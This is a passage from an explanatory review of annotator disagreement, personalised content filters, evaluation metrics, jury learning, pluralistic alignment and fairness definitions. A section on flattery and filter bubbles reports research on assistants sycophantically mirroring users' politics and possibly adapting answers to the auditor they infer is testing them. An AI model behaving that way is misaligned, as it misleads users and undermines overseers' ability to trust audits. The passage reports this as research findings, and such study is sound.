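The next step corrects the votes. If a share *s* of them are "toxic", the estimated share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is

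(*s* − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*).

A vote of six to four becomes about 65% to 35%. The paper's worked example sets 18% of the labels aside and splits the rest 54 to 28, nearly the same ratio. If the minority's share is smaller than *p*, the researchers attribute all of it to slips and treat the item as unanimous. Finally, they draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the classifier against them with any ordinary metric.

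They first scored an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and which would therefore be perfect in a conventional test.

| Task | Score against raw individual labels | Score against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
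| Meaning of an ambiguous word (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a picture (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Majority labels are a reasonable standard for word meanings, but for judgments of credibility, even a perfect predictor of the majority label would contradict more than a third of the annotators' stable opinions. Gordon and colleagues also re-scored a real toxicity classifier, whose design was popular in a Kaggle competition. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall, the share of "toxic" labels that it correctly predicted, fell from 0.827 to 0.499.

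The classifier is now old, but the limits on accuracy come from the votes, so no newer model can exceed them while giving everyone the same answer. A model could exceed the AUC of 0.734 without personalisation if it ranked comments by the share of people who object to them. Gordon and colleagues treat that figure as a ceiling too, but their hypothetical classifier only answers yes or no.

The correction is also approximate. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, using the most frequent answer as a proxy for the primary label. The method moved accuracy only 27.4% of the way from the uncorrected score to the score on these better labels, and AUC 35.5% of the way. Many datasets have no repeated labels, so for these the researchers estimate *p* from how well a statistical model can predict each annotator's labels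 from those of similar annotators. On the toxicity data, this alternative gave an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. The correction also treats consistent mistakes, such as regularly misreading sarcasm, as opinions.

Like soft labels, the method estimates how many people would agree with a classifier but does not identify them, which is its main limitation for a study of fairness.

### Scoring individual predictions

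The organisers of the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition dropped majority labels from their scoring. For systems that predicted each annotator's label, Leonardelli and colleagues calculated the share of an item's annotators whose labels the system got wrong and averaged this over items. For rating scales, they measured how far each prediction was from the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale's length.

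Individuals' labels were hard to predict when there were many annotators. In a dataset of social media replies, 506 annotators had judged whether a reply was ironic. Always predicting the most frequent label gave an error rate of 31.6%, and only the winning team did significantly better, with 28.9%. Results were much better on a natural language inference dataset, where the best team reduced the error from 34.5% to 12.4%. But the same four people had labelled that whole dataset and explained their labels, and the team used the explanations. The users of a public filter are more like the 506 annotators than these four. The competition also didn't test predictions for new users, because every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data.

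Even this score can hide which annotators the errors affect. If four annotators label every item and a system mispredicts one of their labels each time, its error rate is 25%, whether the errors always affect the same person or are spread across all four. Measuring accuracy separately for each annotator would distinguish the two cases. Balayn plotted these accuracies and found many annotators whose labels the models predicted very well or very badly. However, the plots did not clearly separate the models, and their shape depended on how many difficult sentences the test data contained.

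It is more informative to relate a model's accuracy for each person to other facts about that person. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* for several kinds of annotator-specific models, using what they describe as the largest collection so far of datasets with individual ratings on a scale. The models were generally more accurate for annotators who tended to agree with others. Having more labels from an annotator did not significantly improve accuracy, so collecting more data from dissenters may not be enough to close the gap.

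Evaluation can also hide disagreement between whole populations of annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares language-model judges separately with different annotator pools, and concludes that the pools disagree widely on individual items but that small leaderboards hide this disagreement. A leaderboard ranks systems by their average results, so two pools can produce the same ranking even if they prefer different answers to many questions.

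### Scoring predicted vote distributions

Other metrics compare a predicted soft label with the actual votes. Researchers have often used cross-entropy, which is

−Σ *pₖ* log *qₖ*,

where *pₖ* is the share of votes for label *k* and *qₖ* is the predicted share. Both Leonardelli and colleagues and Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 study by Rizzi and others that found faults in it, including a lack of symmetry, and some short calculations show what can go wrong.

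Under cross-entropy, where lower scores are better, a perfect prediction for a tied comment scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Predicting a 60–40 split for a unanimous comment scores 0.51, so a bad prediction on an easy comment scores better than a perfect one on a contested comment. Subtracting the lowest possible score for each comment fixes this, but errors of the same size can still be penalised differently. If the real split is 70–30, predicting 90–10 adds about twice as much to the score as predicting 50–50, although both are 20 points off. If nine of ten annotators agree and the model predicts with certainty that all of them will, its score is infinite.

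The 2025 competition used two other distances. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, so it penalises the 90–10 and 50–50 predictions equally. But it ignores the order of labels. If everyone rates a remark 6 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting that everyone will say 5 is penalised as much as predicting that everyone will say 1. For rating scales, the organisers therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share of votes by how far it would have to move along the scale to match the actual ratings. The two wrong predictions then score 1 and 5.

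The Manhattan distance can penalise a system for correctly predicting the size of a small minority. Suppose 10% of people would call a reply ironic and five people, chosen at random, label it. The chance that none of the five says "ironic" is 59%. A system that predicts 0% will be at an average distance of 0.20 from the recorded votes, while one that predicts the true 10% will be at 0.24. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when the prediction matches the true proportion. The problem is relevant to the irony data, which averages about five labels per item. One of the two teams that tied for first place on the irony data's soft labels had trained its system to minimise the Manhattan distance.

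A model can also score well on vote distributions but predict individuals' labels poorly. On the irony data, one team's distance was 0.466, clearly better than the 0.518 from always predicting the most frequent distribution. Yet its error rate on individual labels was 41.4%, much worse than the 31.6% from always predicting the most frequent label. Gordon and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a filter that treats all users the same must still either show a comment or hide it, however well it predicts the votes.

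### Seven specifications for an evaluation dataset

Better metrics help little if the test data leave out the people a system serves badly. Balayn and Bozzon describe an evaluation dataset as items, annotators and the labels that link them. They propose seven specifications for building such a dataset and check the Wikipedia toxicity data against each.

| Specification | What developers should do | The Wikipedia data |
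|---|---|---|
| Bias and its metric | Choose a definition and a metric that suit the application | Bias defined as unequal performance across users |
| User features | List protected attributes, traits that make users similar, and other traits that influence opinions | Age, gender and education, chosen from psychology research |
| Annotators | Match the real users or balance the groups, depending on the metric | No target set, and some groups very small |
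| Items | Choose items like those the system will encounter | No specific application to compare with |
| Labels | Obtain enough labels on each item from every group | Ten per comment, too few for all combinations of traits |
| Collection | Select items, recruit annotators to match the targets, then gather labels, repeating as needed | Gathered to find one correct label per comment |
| Reporting | Publish the definitions, the target and actual distributions, and each group's scores | Group scores show whose opinions the models predict badly |

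Developers should choose a metric before collecting data, because the metric determines what data they need. To estimate how satisfied users are on average, they need annotators who resemble the user population. To compare the oldest users with the youngest, they need enough of both, even if one group is rare. The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two genders, three age bands and two levels of education make twelve groups, so ten labels per comment cannot include even one from each.

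Balayn and Bozzon compared two models to show why the composition of the test data matters. One was trained on majority labels and the other on individual opinions and user features. The first was more biased against people who often disagreed with the majority, but both would have appeared unbiased if the test data had contained only annotators who usually agreed with the majority.

The Wikipedia data, the largest public toxicity dataset at the time, fell well short of these specifications. Developers can't easily repair an old dataset, because they may be unable to trace its annotators to ask for missing information. Collecting more personal details from the start raises privacy concerns. Reporting is the easiest improvement, since anyone who has individual labels can publish each group's size and score along with the average.

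### Gaps without a standard of fairness

Balayn and Bozzon want developers to define bias before they collect any data. But Xu and Jurgens find in their survey that most fairness evaluations of models that account for disagreement are descriptive, meaning that they report gaps between groups without an explicit argument about which outcomes are fair. Their examples include AART, which learns a numerical representation of each annotator, and the evaluation framework PERSEVAL.

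Suppose a filter matches younger users' judgements 80% of the time and older users' 75% of the time. This is unfair if fairness requires equal accuracy. But if the older users contradict themselves more often, even an ideal filter would predict their judgements less accurately. The filter might then be fair by a standard that only requires the best available predictions for each group. The five-point gap alone doesn't show which standard is right.

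Xu and Jurgens suggest adapting established fairness criteria, such as statistical parity (equal rates of a given output between groups). They also suggest checking whether a model's predictions for any two annotators differ about as often as those annotators' own labels do. This check would reveal a model that predicts the majority's answer for everyone, but developers would still need a reason to think that reproducing people's disagreements treats them fairly.

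## Should an output follow the user's own opinion?

A developer who wants outputs to follow each user's opinion can base the case on three premises:

1. No answer to the question is correct independently of who judges it.
2. The person who receives the output bears its effects.
3. The system can learn that person's opinion at an acceptable cost.

If the first premise holds, the majority's answer is no more accurate than a dissenter's, so a developer can't use accuracy to justify imposing it. If the second also holds, nobody else has a stake that could justify overriding the dissenter's opinion. The third premise makes personalisation practical.

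Balayn and colleagues argue that a toxicity filter should hide from each person only what that person finds toxic. They mention that a child and an adult may judge the same sentence differently. This example is a problem for their argument, because a filter that followed the child's judgement would show the child anything the child didn't mind, and many parents would object. The argument only works for people who are competent to judge what they should see.

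### Four cases

| Case | Does the correct answer depend on who judges? | Does the recipient bear the effects? | Can the system learn the opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insults in one reader's feed | Yes, for disputed comments | Mostly | Probably, if the reader corrects it |
| Deleting a post for everyone | Yes, for the same comments | No | There is no single opinion to learn |
| Ranking ideas for one expert | Partly | Yes, if only the expert uses the ranking | Possibly, if the expert rates some ideas first |
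| Telling a user whether a policy is just | Partly, at most | Only in part | Often, but this may not help the user |

The first two cases can involve the same comment and the same disagreement about it, but deleting the comment takes it away from its author and everyone who wanted to read it. So the subjectivity of a task alone never justifies personalising its outputs.

In the third case, a language model acts as a judge and ranks, say, 200 research ideas by how promising a particular scientist would find them. The judge should learn from her which questions are worth her time, since that depends on her interests, but it should look up whether someone has already run the experiment. A bad ranking would waste an afternoon of her time. But if she used it to award grants, the applicants would bear most of the effects, and her taste would no longer be enough to justify the order.

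Whether a rent cap is just depends partly on how it would affect rents and housing, which is a factual question. Some philosophers think the moral part has a correct answer too. If they are right, the first premise fails completely. The user may also vote on the policy, which affects other people.

The fourth case also shows that the three premises are not enough, because the user must also want their opinion applied rather than informed or challenged. A reader who filters out insults and an expert who has ideas ranked both want the system to apply their judgement, so that they don't have to read the insults or the bad ideas themselves. Someone who asks whether a policy is just either already has an opinion, and learns nothing from hearing it again, or is trying to form one.

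### Authors, targets and job applicants

A filter on one reader's feed also affects the people whose comments it hides. If nine in ten readers' filters hide a comment, its author loses most of the audience even though nobody deleted the comment. The author has little to complain about when the filters are right, since no reader owes anyone attention. But when a filter hides a comment by mistake, the author loses a reader who would not have objected to it. If filters make this mistake more often with one group's comments, they harm that group even when every reader is satisfied. Parity metrics for authors are meant to detect this kind of harm.

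The people a comment is about have a stronger complaint. Suppose someone posts a woman's home address along with a threat. Her personal filter may hide the post from her, but it still reaches readers who don't mind it, and she is now less likely to find out. The danger to her doesn't depend on what readers think of the post. A platform therefore needs a shared rule for such posts, even if it also offers personal filters.

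Preferences can also be prejudiced. *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* describes a recruiter on a job site whose clicks lead the system to recommend mostly men. The recruiter then interacts mostly with men, which the system treats as further evidence of the recruiter's preferences. The three premises do not support personalisation here, even though it matches those preferences, because the applicants bear the effects and their ability to do the job is partly a matter of fact. The paper proposes limiting personalisation so that every list includes a minimum number of candidates from different groups. It proposes looser limits for music, since any number of people can play the same track. A streaming service could give artists fair exposure across all its users without broadening the recommendations of a listener with narrow tastes.

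A prejudiced reader is a harder case than a prejudiced recruiter. If a reader tends to find African-American English toxic, their filter will learn to hide comments written in it. The reader could have ignored those comments anyway, and each commenter loses only one reader. However, the platform would hide the comments automatically for every such reader, and some of these readers would be embarrassed to learn what their filter had learned. Showing readers what their filter tends to hide and letting them correct it would help the ones who are embarrassed, but not the commenters whom other readers are happy to ignore.

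### Facts mixed with opinions

When a question mixes fact and opinion, an assistant could give everyone the same facts and adapt only the rest to each user. Recent experiments show how well assistants do this.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants. In most of them, a scripted user first revealed a randomly chosen opinion in small talk. The user then asked a question on the same topic, pressed twice for a direct answer, and asked the assistant to guess their ideology. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza, which served as a control with nothing at stake.

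All six assistants adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so they were able to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of them gave firm answers whatever the user believed, while Grok went furthest in accommodating climate sceptics. On abortion, they behaved very differently:

| Assistant | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Took a position and moved towards each user's view |
| Gemma 4 | Declined to take a position with nearly everyone |
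| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, without moving towards their view |
| Grok 4.3 | Moved towards conservative users and gave liberal users centrist answers |

So most of the assistants did distinguish settled questions from contested ones, as a defender of personalisation would want. But Timoneda chose topics that were mainly settled or mainly contested. A question such as "Is a carbon tax just?" involves both kinds of issue, and the experiment gives little evidence on whether an assistant that adapts its moral judgement would keep the facts the same. A safer way to answer is to state the facts and then say which conclusion follows from which values, so that the user can see which parts depend on opinion.

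Timoneda also points out that an average score hides these differences. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), an assistant that refuses everyone, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that mirrors each user could all average 5. Users can't detect the differences either, because each sees only their own conversation.

### Flattery and filter bubbles

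Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users to please them. Timoneda explains that it comes partly from training, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. Sycophancy is difficult to tell from good personalisation because both bring the answer closer to the user's opinion.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines sycophancy as excessive mirroring of the user's perspective. Participants compared two explanations of each of ten political topics, one that a model wrote after seeing their earlier conversations and one that it wrote without them. They rated how similar each explanation was to their own political views on a four-point scale. These ratings can't show when mirroring becomes excessive. To find that out, researchers would have to ask what the user wanted from the answer, because mirroring is fine in a speech drafted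 for the user but a fault in an explanation they will use to make up their mind.

Models sometimes adapt to opinions that the user hasn't expressed. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates adapting to a stated opinion from adapting to an identity label such as a party. With only a label, the model has to guess what people with that label think, so it may attribute to users opinions they don't hold, which is again the ecological fallacy. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers still varied with the politics that ChatGPT had inferred. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok likewise extended its accommodation from abortion to gun control, which the user had not mentioned.

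Turning personalisation off does not guarantee a neutral answer. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers were most similar to those it gave left-leaning users. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that models may still be adapting their answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them.

Flattery matters because conversations with assistants can change people's minds. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* cites studies in which these conversations made attitudes on contested issues more extreme and increased people's confidence in biased views. But Timoneda also cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. An assistant that mirrored a conspiracy theorist's views would lose that benefit.

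A filter bubble forms when a system keeps showing someone what they already agree with. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that personalised language models could create such bubbles through feedback loops. People can only rate what they see, so once a system stops showing someone a kind of content, it gets no evidence that they might now want it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues draw largely on evidence from social media and recommender systems, and they do not try to estimate how likely or severe the harm would be.

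Balayn and colleagues make the opposite claim, that systems reinforce filter bubbles by always ignoring minority opinions. Both claims can be true, because a filter based on the majority's sensitivities puts everyone in the same bubble, while personal filters put each reader in their own. Which is worse depends on what the filter hides. A reader who never sees crude insults misses little. But half the annotators also called the comment about Israeli policies toxic, and a reader whose filter hides comments like that one will see fewer political claims that they dislike. A developer could reduce this risk by letting people filter insults but not topics or viewpoints, although that comment shows how hard it can be to separate insults from the views they accompany.

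Personalisation doesn't have to narrow what people see. Kirk and colleagues note that a user may prefer answers that present a range of viewpoints, and a system that follows this preference would broaden the information they see.

### The cost of learning an opinion

The third premise may be the weakest in practice. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested how well models learn about people from real conversations. Annotators were uncertain about many of the traits a model extracted, and in 53.9% of these cases the problem was overgeneralisation. For example, the model recorded a user as learning French because of a single translation request. It also attributed a fictional cover letter's five years of marketing experience to the user.

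Models also used too much of what they had learned about a user. Human annotators considered about 20% of a user's traits relevant to a new prompt, while the models chose 40–60%. Even when models received only the relevant traits, annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. The annotators were not the users, so this figure may underestimate the benefit of personalisation. Some errors are easy to fix. In a small test, a second model flagged unsupported traits for revision, and the share of traits that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

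However, better inference makes the privacy problem worse. The assistants in Timoneda's experiment could place users on a general ideological scale from their opinions on one topic. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between inferring traits from conversations, which profiles users who may never have agreed to it, and asking for ratings, which makes users do the work. They add that minority communities may have to do more of this work because the default serves them less well. A dissenter would then have to give up more time and personal information than other users to get equally good service.

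A system can avoid some of these problems by asking users for less personal information. A reader who wants to hide insults can say so without revealing their age or politics. Balayn and colleagues suggest using demographics as inputs, which is more intrusive, and they acknowledge that this creates a trade-off between fairness, accuracy and privacy.

### Who sets the limits

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers of rules. The company that provides the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. That company, or another that builds a product on the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements, such as requiring the product to present several viewpoints when someone asks whether to legalise cannabis. Users decide everything else, and no tier can override the one above it. For example, a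 user might be allowed to make the assistant rude but not racist.

In the 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues relate these limits to political philosophy. For instance, John Stuart Mill's harm principle would permit personalisation that harms nobody else. This principle is close to the second premise and explains why the insult filter belongs in the users' tier and the post with the home address does not.

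The middle tier is less satisfactory. It covers legal but contested content, so companies decide how far an assistant may follow someone's politics. Kirk and colleagues expect companies to differ, with one allowing far-left and far-right assistants and another only centrist ones. Timoneda's results show that assistants do differ in this way, and that their behaviour can change without notice. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only the conservatives.

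### Predicting a jury's verdict

Some decisions, such as whether a platform deletes a post, have to be the same for everyone. The platform can still take disagreement into account by choosing whose opinions count. If it uses a majority vote, whose opinions count depends on who happened to label the data.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose making the choice explicit. (Gordon also led the work on the disagreement deconvolution.) They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Their method has five steps:

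1. A moderator fills twelve seats by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men, or by naming individual annotators.
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. It combines the text with what it has learned about that annotator and about the groups they belong to.
3. The program draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who match the specification.
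4. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
5. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict, and calls the comment toxic if this is at least 1.

In the earlier notation, this builds an *f(x,u)* and combines its predictions into a single *f(x)*. The program also reports how many of the sampled juries would have decided differently and finds the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. Suppose one group's predicted ratings average 1.3 and another's 0.5. A jury with six members from each averages 0.9, so the comment stays up. Moving two seats to the first group raises the average to 1.03, and the platform deletes the comment.

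Moderators can also vary the jury's makeup by topic, for example by including more women for comments about women. This gives the people a comment is about a say in how it is judged, unlike a filter that follows each reader's opinion.

Predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that gave everyone the same prediction and 0.81 for one that personalised only by group. The benefit was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The test used new comments but the same annotators, so the result fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that models can learn the habits of people they have data on.

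Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of seats held by people who were not white was 2.9 times their share of the original annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be the more divisive ones. Some verdicts would probably have changed even without a change in whose opinions counted, because the jury model also predicted the ratings of the dataset's own annotators, ten to a comment, with an average error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries drawn at random from the same model would separate the effect of jury composition from the effect of the model.

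Choosing a jury does not guarantee a fair result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, but they defend the method as a fair procedure if platforms publish the jury's composition and let people challenge it. They also warn that platforms might use juries to avoid responsibility for their decisions. The jury metaphor is also limited, because these "jurors" are predictions about people who once labelled some comments, and they do not hear each other's arguments as real jurors do. The people behind the predictions may not want a platform to store details such as their sexual orientation for use in jury selection.

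### Presenting several views

An assistant can answer a question about justice without choosing one verdict. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, and personalisation is one example. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

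Answering at random in proportion to users' opinions suits simulated surveys better than advice. If 70% of users favour one answer and 30% another, a model that does this matches a user's opinion 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always gives the majority's answer does so 70% of the time. However, the random model matches the minority's opinion 30% of the time instead of never.

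Presenting several answers fits the policy question much better, because it helps users who are still making up their minds and doesn't require the assistant to know their politics. The main risk is false balance, where a fringe claim appears to have as much support as a well-founded one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that language models were poor at this when they wrote. Someone also has to decide which answers count as reasonable. If the threshold is 10% of the population, an opinion that 8% hold is left out, so the method still excludes some opinions, though fewer than a majority label does.

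*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that each of Sorensen's three aims needs its own evidence. In particular, a model that changes its answer when someone specifies a perspective has not necessarily represented that perspective faithfully. Likewise, an assistant that adapts to users' politics can shift its answer towards the views of conservatives in general without matching what a particular conservative thinks.

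### One model for users who disagree

Sometimes a developer needs one model that gives everyone the same answer, for instance because it can't tell users apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds that a shared model may be better when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. The paper proves several results about how well such a model can serve people who disagree.

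One analysis divides users into types. Each type has its own score for every answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses these scores to give the probability that a user of that type prefers one answer to another. A developer who builds a single model for all users has to combine the scores of the different types. People's choices don't contain enough information to identify the answer that is best for the worst-off type, though choosing that answer might seem fair.

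Suppose type A scores a brief answer 2 and a detailed one 0, while type B scores them 0 and 1. Only the difference between a type's scores affects its choices, so adding 10 to both of a type's scores fits the data equally well. If we add 10 to B's scores, the lowest score is 2 for the brief answer and 0 for the detailed one, so the rule picks the brief answer. If we add 10 to A's scores instead, the lowest scores are 0 and 1, and the rule picks the detailed one. Adding up the scores favours the brief answer in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) avoids this problem. They weight all users equally, which gives the average score, but accept that policymakers might have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

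They also show that no method can reliably rank answers by average score from anonymous comparisons. For example, if 70% of users prefer answer 1 by one point and 30% prefer answer 2 by four points, answer 1 wins about 52% of comparisons, although answer 2 has the higher average score. If everyone instead preferred answer 1 by 0.07 points, it would also win about 52% of comparisons, but it would have the higher average score. The votes are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them which answer is better on average.

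In practice, developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without first building a reward model. Given enough data, DPO favours answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. This can reward mediocrity. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types who score summaries as follows:

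| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but by the Bradley–Terry formula it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO prefers it. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators saw. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking for 306 of them and the top answer for 136, even with unlimited data.

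Knowing who gave which label helps. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair of answers. If developers keep only the pairs on which all types agree, the probability that they agree on answer 1 is

σ(Σ Δᵤ),

where Δᵤ is the amount by which type *u* scores answer 1 above answer 2. The sum of these differences is the average multiplied by the number of types, so the unanimous pairs are enough to recover the ranking by average score. In a test with three simulated types, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average ranking from 89.6% to 93.9%.

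However, this method discards every pair of answers on which the types disagree. If ten types each chose between two answers at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such comparisons must ignore these pairs if it is guaranteed to find the best shared model.

The average also has a weakness as a standard of fairness. The Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a person's preference by how consistently they express it, so people who contradict themselves count as having weak preferences, even if they care a great deal and just find the comparison difficult.

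To use all the data, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and relabelling the comparisons with those averages. A developer can then build one chatbot that serves everyone fairly on average, but must first learn what each type of user wants, so a single shared model doesn't avoid the third premise's problem.

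## What standard fairness metrics assume about the correct answer

Developers need to check that a model treats people fairly, whether or not it is personalised. Balayn and Bozzon observe that most research on unfairness concerns models that classify people, for example to decide who gets a loan. The correct answer there is the same for every user, because a borrower either repays or defaults. On a subjective task the correct answer depends on the user, and some standard metrics are better suited to this than others.

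### Three definitions

Write *ŷ* for the system's output, *y* for the correct label and *g* for a person's group. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a given output to be equally common in both groups:

P(*ŷ* = 1 | *g* = 0) = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *g* = 1).

Under demographic parity, a bank that lends to 60% of the men who apply must also lend to 60% of the women who apply. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this rule. The bank could comply by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. And if men and women repay at different rates, a bank that predicted every repayment perfectly and lent only to the applicants who would repay would break the rule.

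They propose equalised odds instead, which compares only people with the same correct label:

P(*ŷ* = 1 | *g* = 0, *y* = *k*) = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *g* = 1, *y* = *k*), for *k* = 0 and *k* = 1.

Equalized odds requires a predictor to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups, so a perfect predictor always passes. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies only to people whose correct label is the favourable one. In lending, for example, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in either group.

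Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it for any two people *u* and *v* as

D(*M*(*u*), *M*(*v*)) ≤ *d*(*u*, *v*).

Here *M*(*u*) gives the probability of each output for person *u*, D is the distance between two people's output probabilities, and *d* is how much those people differ in ways relevant to the task. If *d* is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most ten percentage points.

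Equalised odds explicitly depends on a correct label. Individual fairness depends on one indirectly, because Dwork and colleagues want the distance metric *d* to express the "ground truth" about who is similar or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. Demographic parity needs no correct label, which is why *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) adopts it for combining the labels of biased annotators.

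### A filter that matches every user

One can apply the group metrics to a personalised filter by counting pairs of a user and a comment, and replacing *y* with *y*ᵤ, the label that the user would give the comment. The formula for demographic parity stays the same because it does not include *y*. Equalised odds now compares women and men on how often the filter hides comments they find toxic, and on how often it hides comments they find harmless.

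Suppose that everyone reads the same 100 comments. All the women call the same 30 toxic, and all the men call the same 20 of those 30 toxic. Men are in the majority, so their labels are the majority labels. One filter hides from each user exactly the comments that user finds toxic. Another hides from everyone the 20 comments that the majority labels toxic.

| Test | Personalised filter | Shared filter |
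|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails by 10 points: hides 30% of comments from women and 20% from men | Passes: hides 20% from both |
| Equalised odds, majority label | Fails: wrongly hides 12.5% of "harmless" comments from women and none from men | Passes: no errors |
| Equalised odds, user's own label | Passes: no errors | Fails: hides 67% of what women find toxic and all of what men find toxic |

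The 12.5% comes from the ten comments that only women find toxic, out of the 80 with a majority label of harmless. Those ten count as errors even though the women wanted them hidden. A developer who relied on the upper two rows would choose the shared filter, which makes no mistakes for men but shows every woman ten comments she objects to.

Researchers on recommender systems found the same problem with demographic parity. *Beyond Parity* (2017) argues that parity is only appropriate when preferences are unrelated to attributes such as gender, and that enforcing it elsewhere can seriously damage recommendations. The personalised filter could only reach parity by showing women comments they find toxic or hiding comments from men that they don't mind. Neither group would want that. Neither would want to swap filters with the other group either, and a separate family of preference-based conditions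 is built on this idea.

A gap in demographic parity is worth investigating when nobody has asked the users for their labels, because it may be the only available sign of a problem. But it can't show whether the filter's outputs reflect users' opinions or a stereotype about them.

Equalised odds is much better suited to *y*ᵤ, though the usual way of enforcing it may not help. Hardt and colleagues describe how to adjust a finished predictor using only its outputs and each person's group. For the shared filter, the adjustment with the fewest errors would be to show men a random third of the comments they find toxic, so that it hides 67% for both groups. Women gain nothing, because the filter's outputs contain no information about the ten comments it misses. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by serving the better-served people worse. However, Hardt and colleagues point out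 that their criterion puts the developer at a disadvantage when predictions are poor, which gives the developer a reason to collect better data, in this case women's labels.

### Similar demographics or similar opinions

Individual fairness could permit or rule out a personalised filter, depending on what makes two users similar. Two women of the same age and education may disagree about a comment. If similarity means similar demographics, the distance *d* between them is close to zero and the filter has to treat them almost identically, so it can't satisfy both. If similarity means similar opinions, the filter may hide the comment from one and show it to the other.

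The distance also has to be specific to the comment. Suppose *d* is the share of past comments that two users labelled differently, and it is 15% for one pair. The probability of hiding a comment can then differ by at most 15 percentage points between them, even if they hold opposite opinions on that comment. One could instead set *d* to 0 for comments they would label the same way and 1 for the rest. A perfect personalised filter would pass this test, but checking it requires the labels that the filter is supposed to predict.

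The choice of distance also affects the group comparison. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees approximate demographic parity only if the two groups are close together under *d*. If *d* is based on opinions, women and men are far apart on the ten disputed comments, so individual fairness allows the filter's 10-point gap.

A shared filter meets the condition under every definition of similarity because it treats all users identically, so D is always zero. Dwork and colleagues note that such a solution always exists, and they use a separate measure of usefulness to choose among the classifiers that satisfy their condition. This is a serious limitation for a study of disagreement, because the condition restricts how differently a system may treat similar people but not how similarly it may treat people who disagree.

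### Readers, authors and people mentioned

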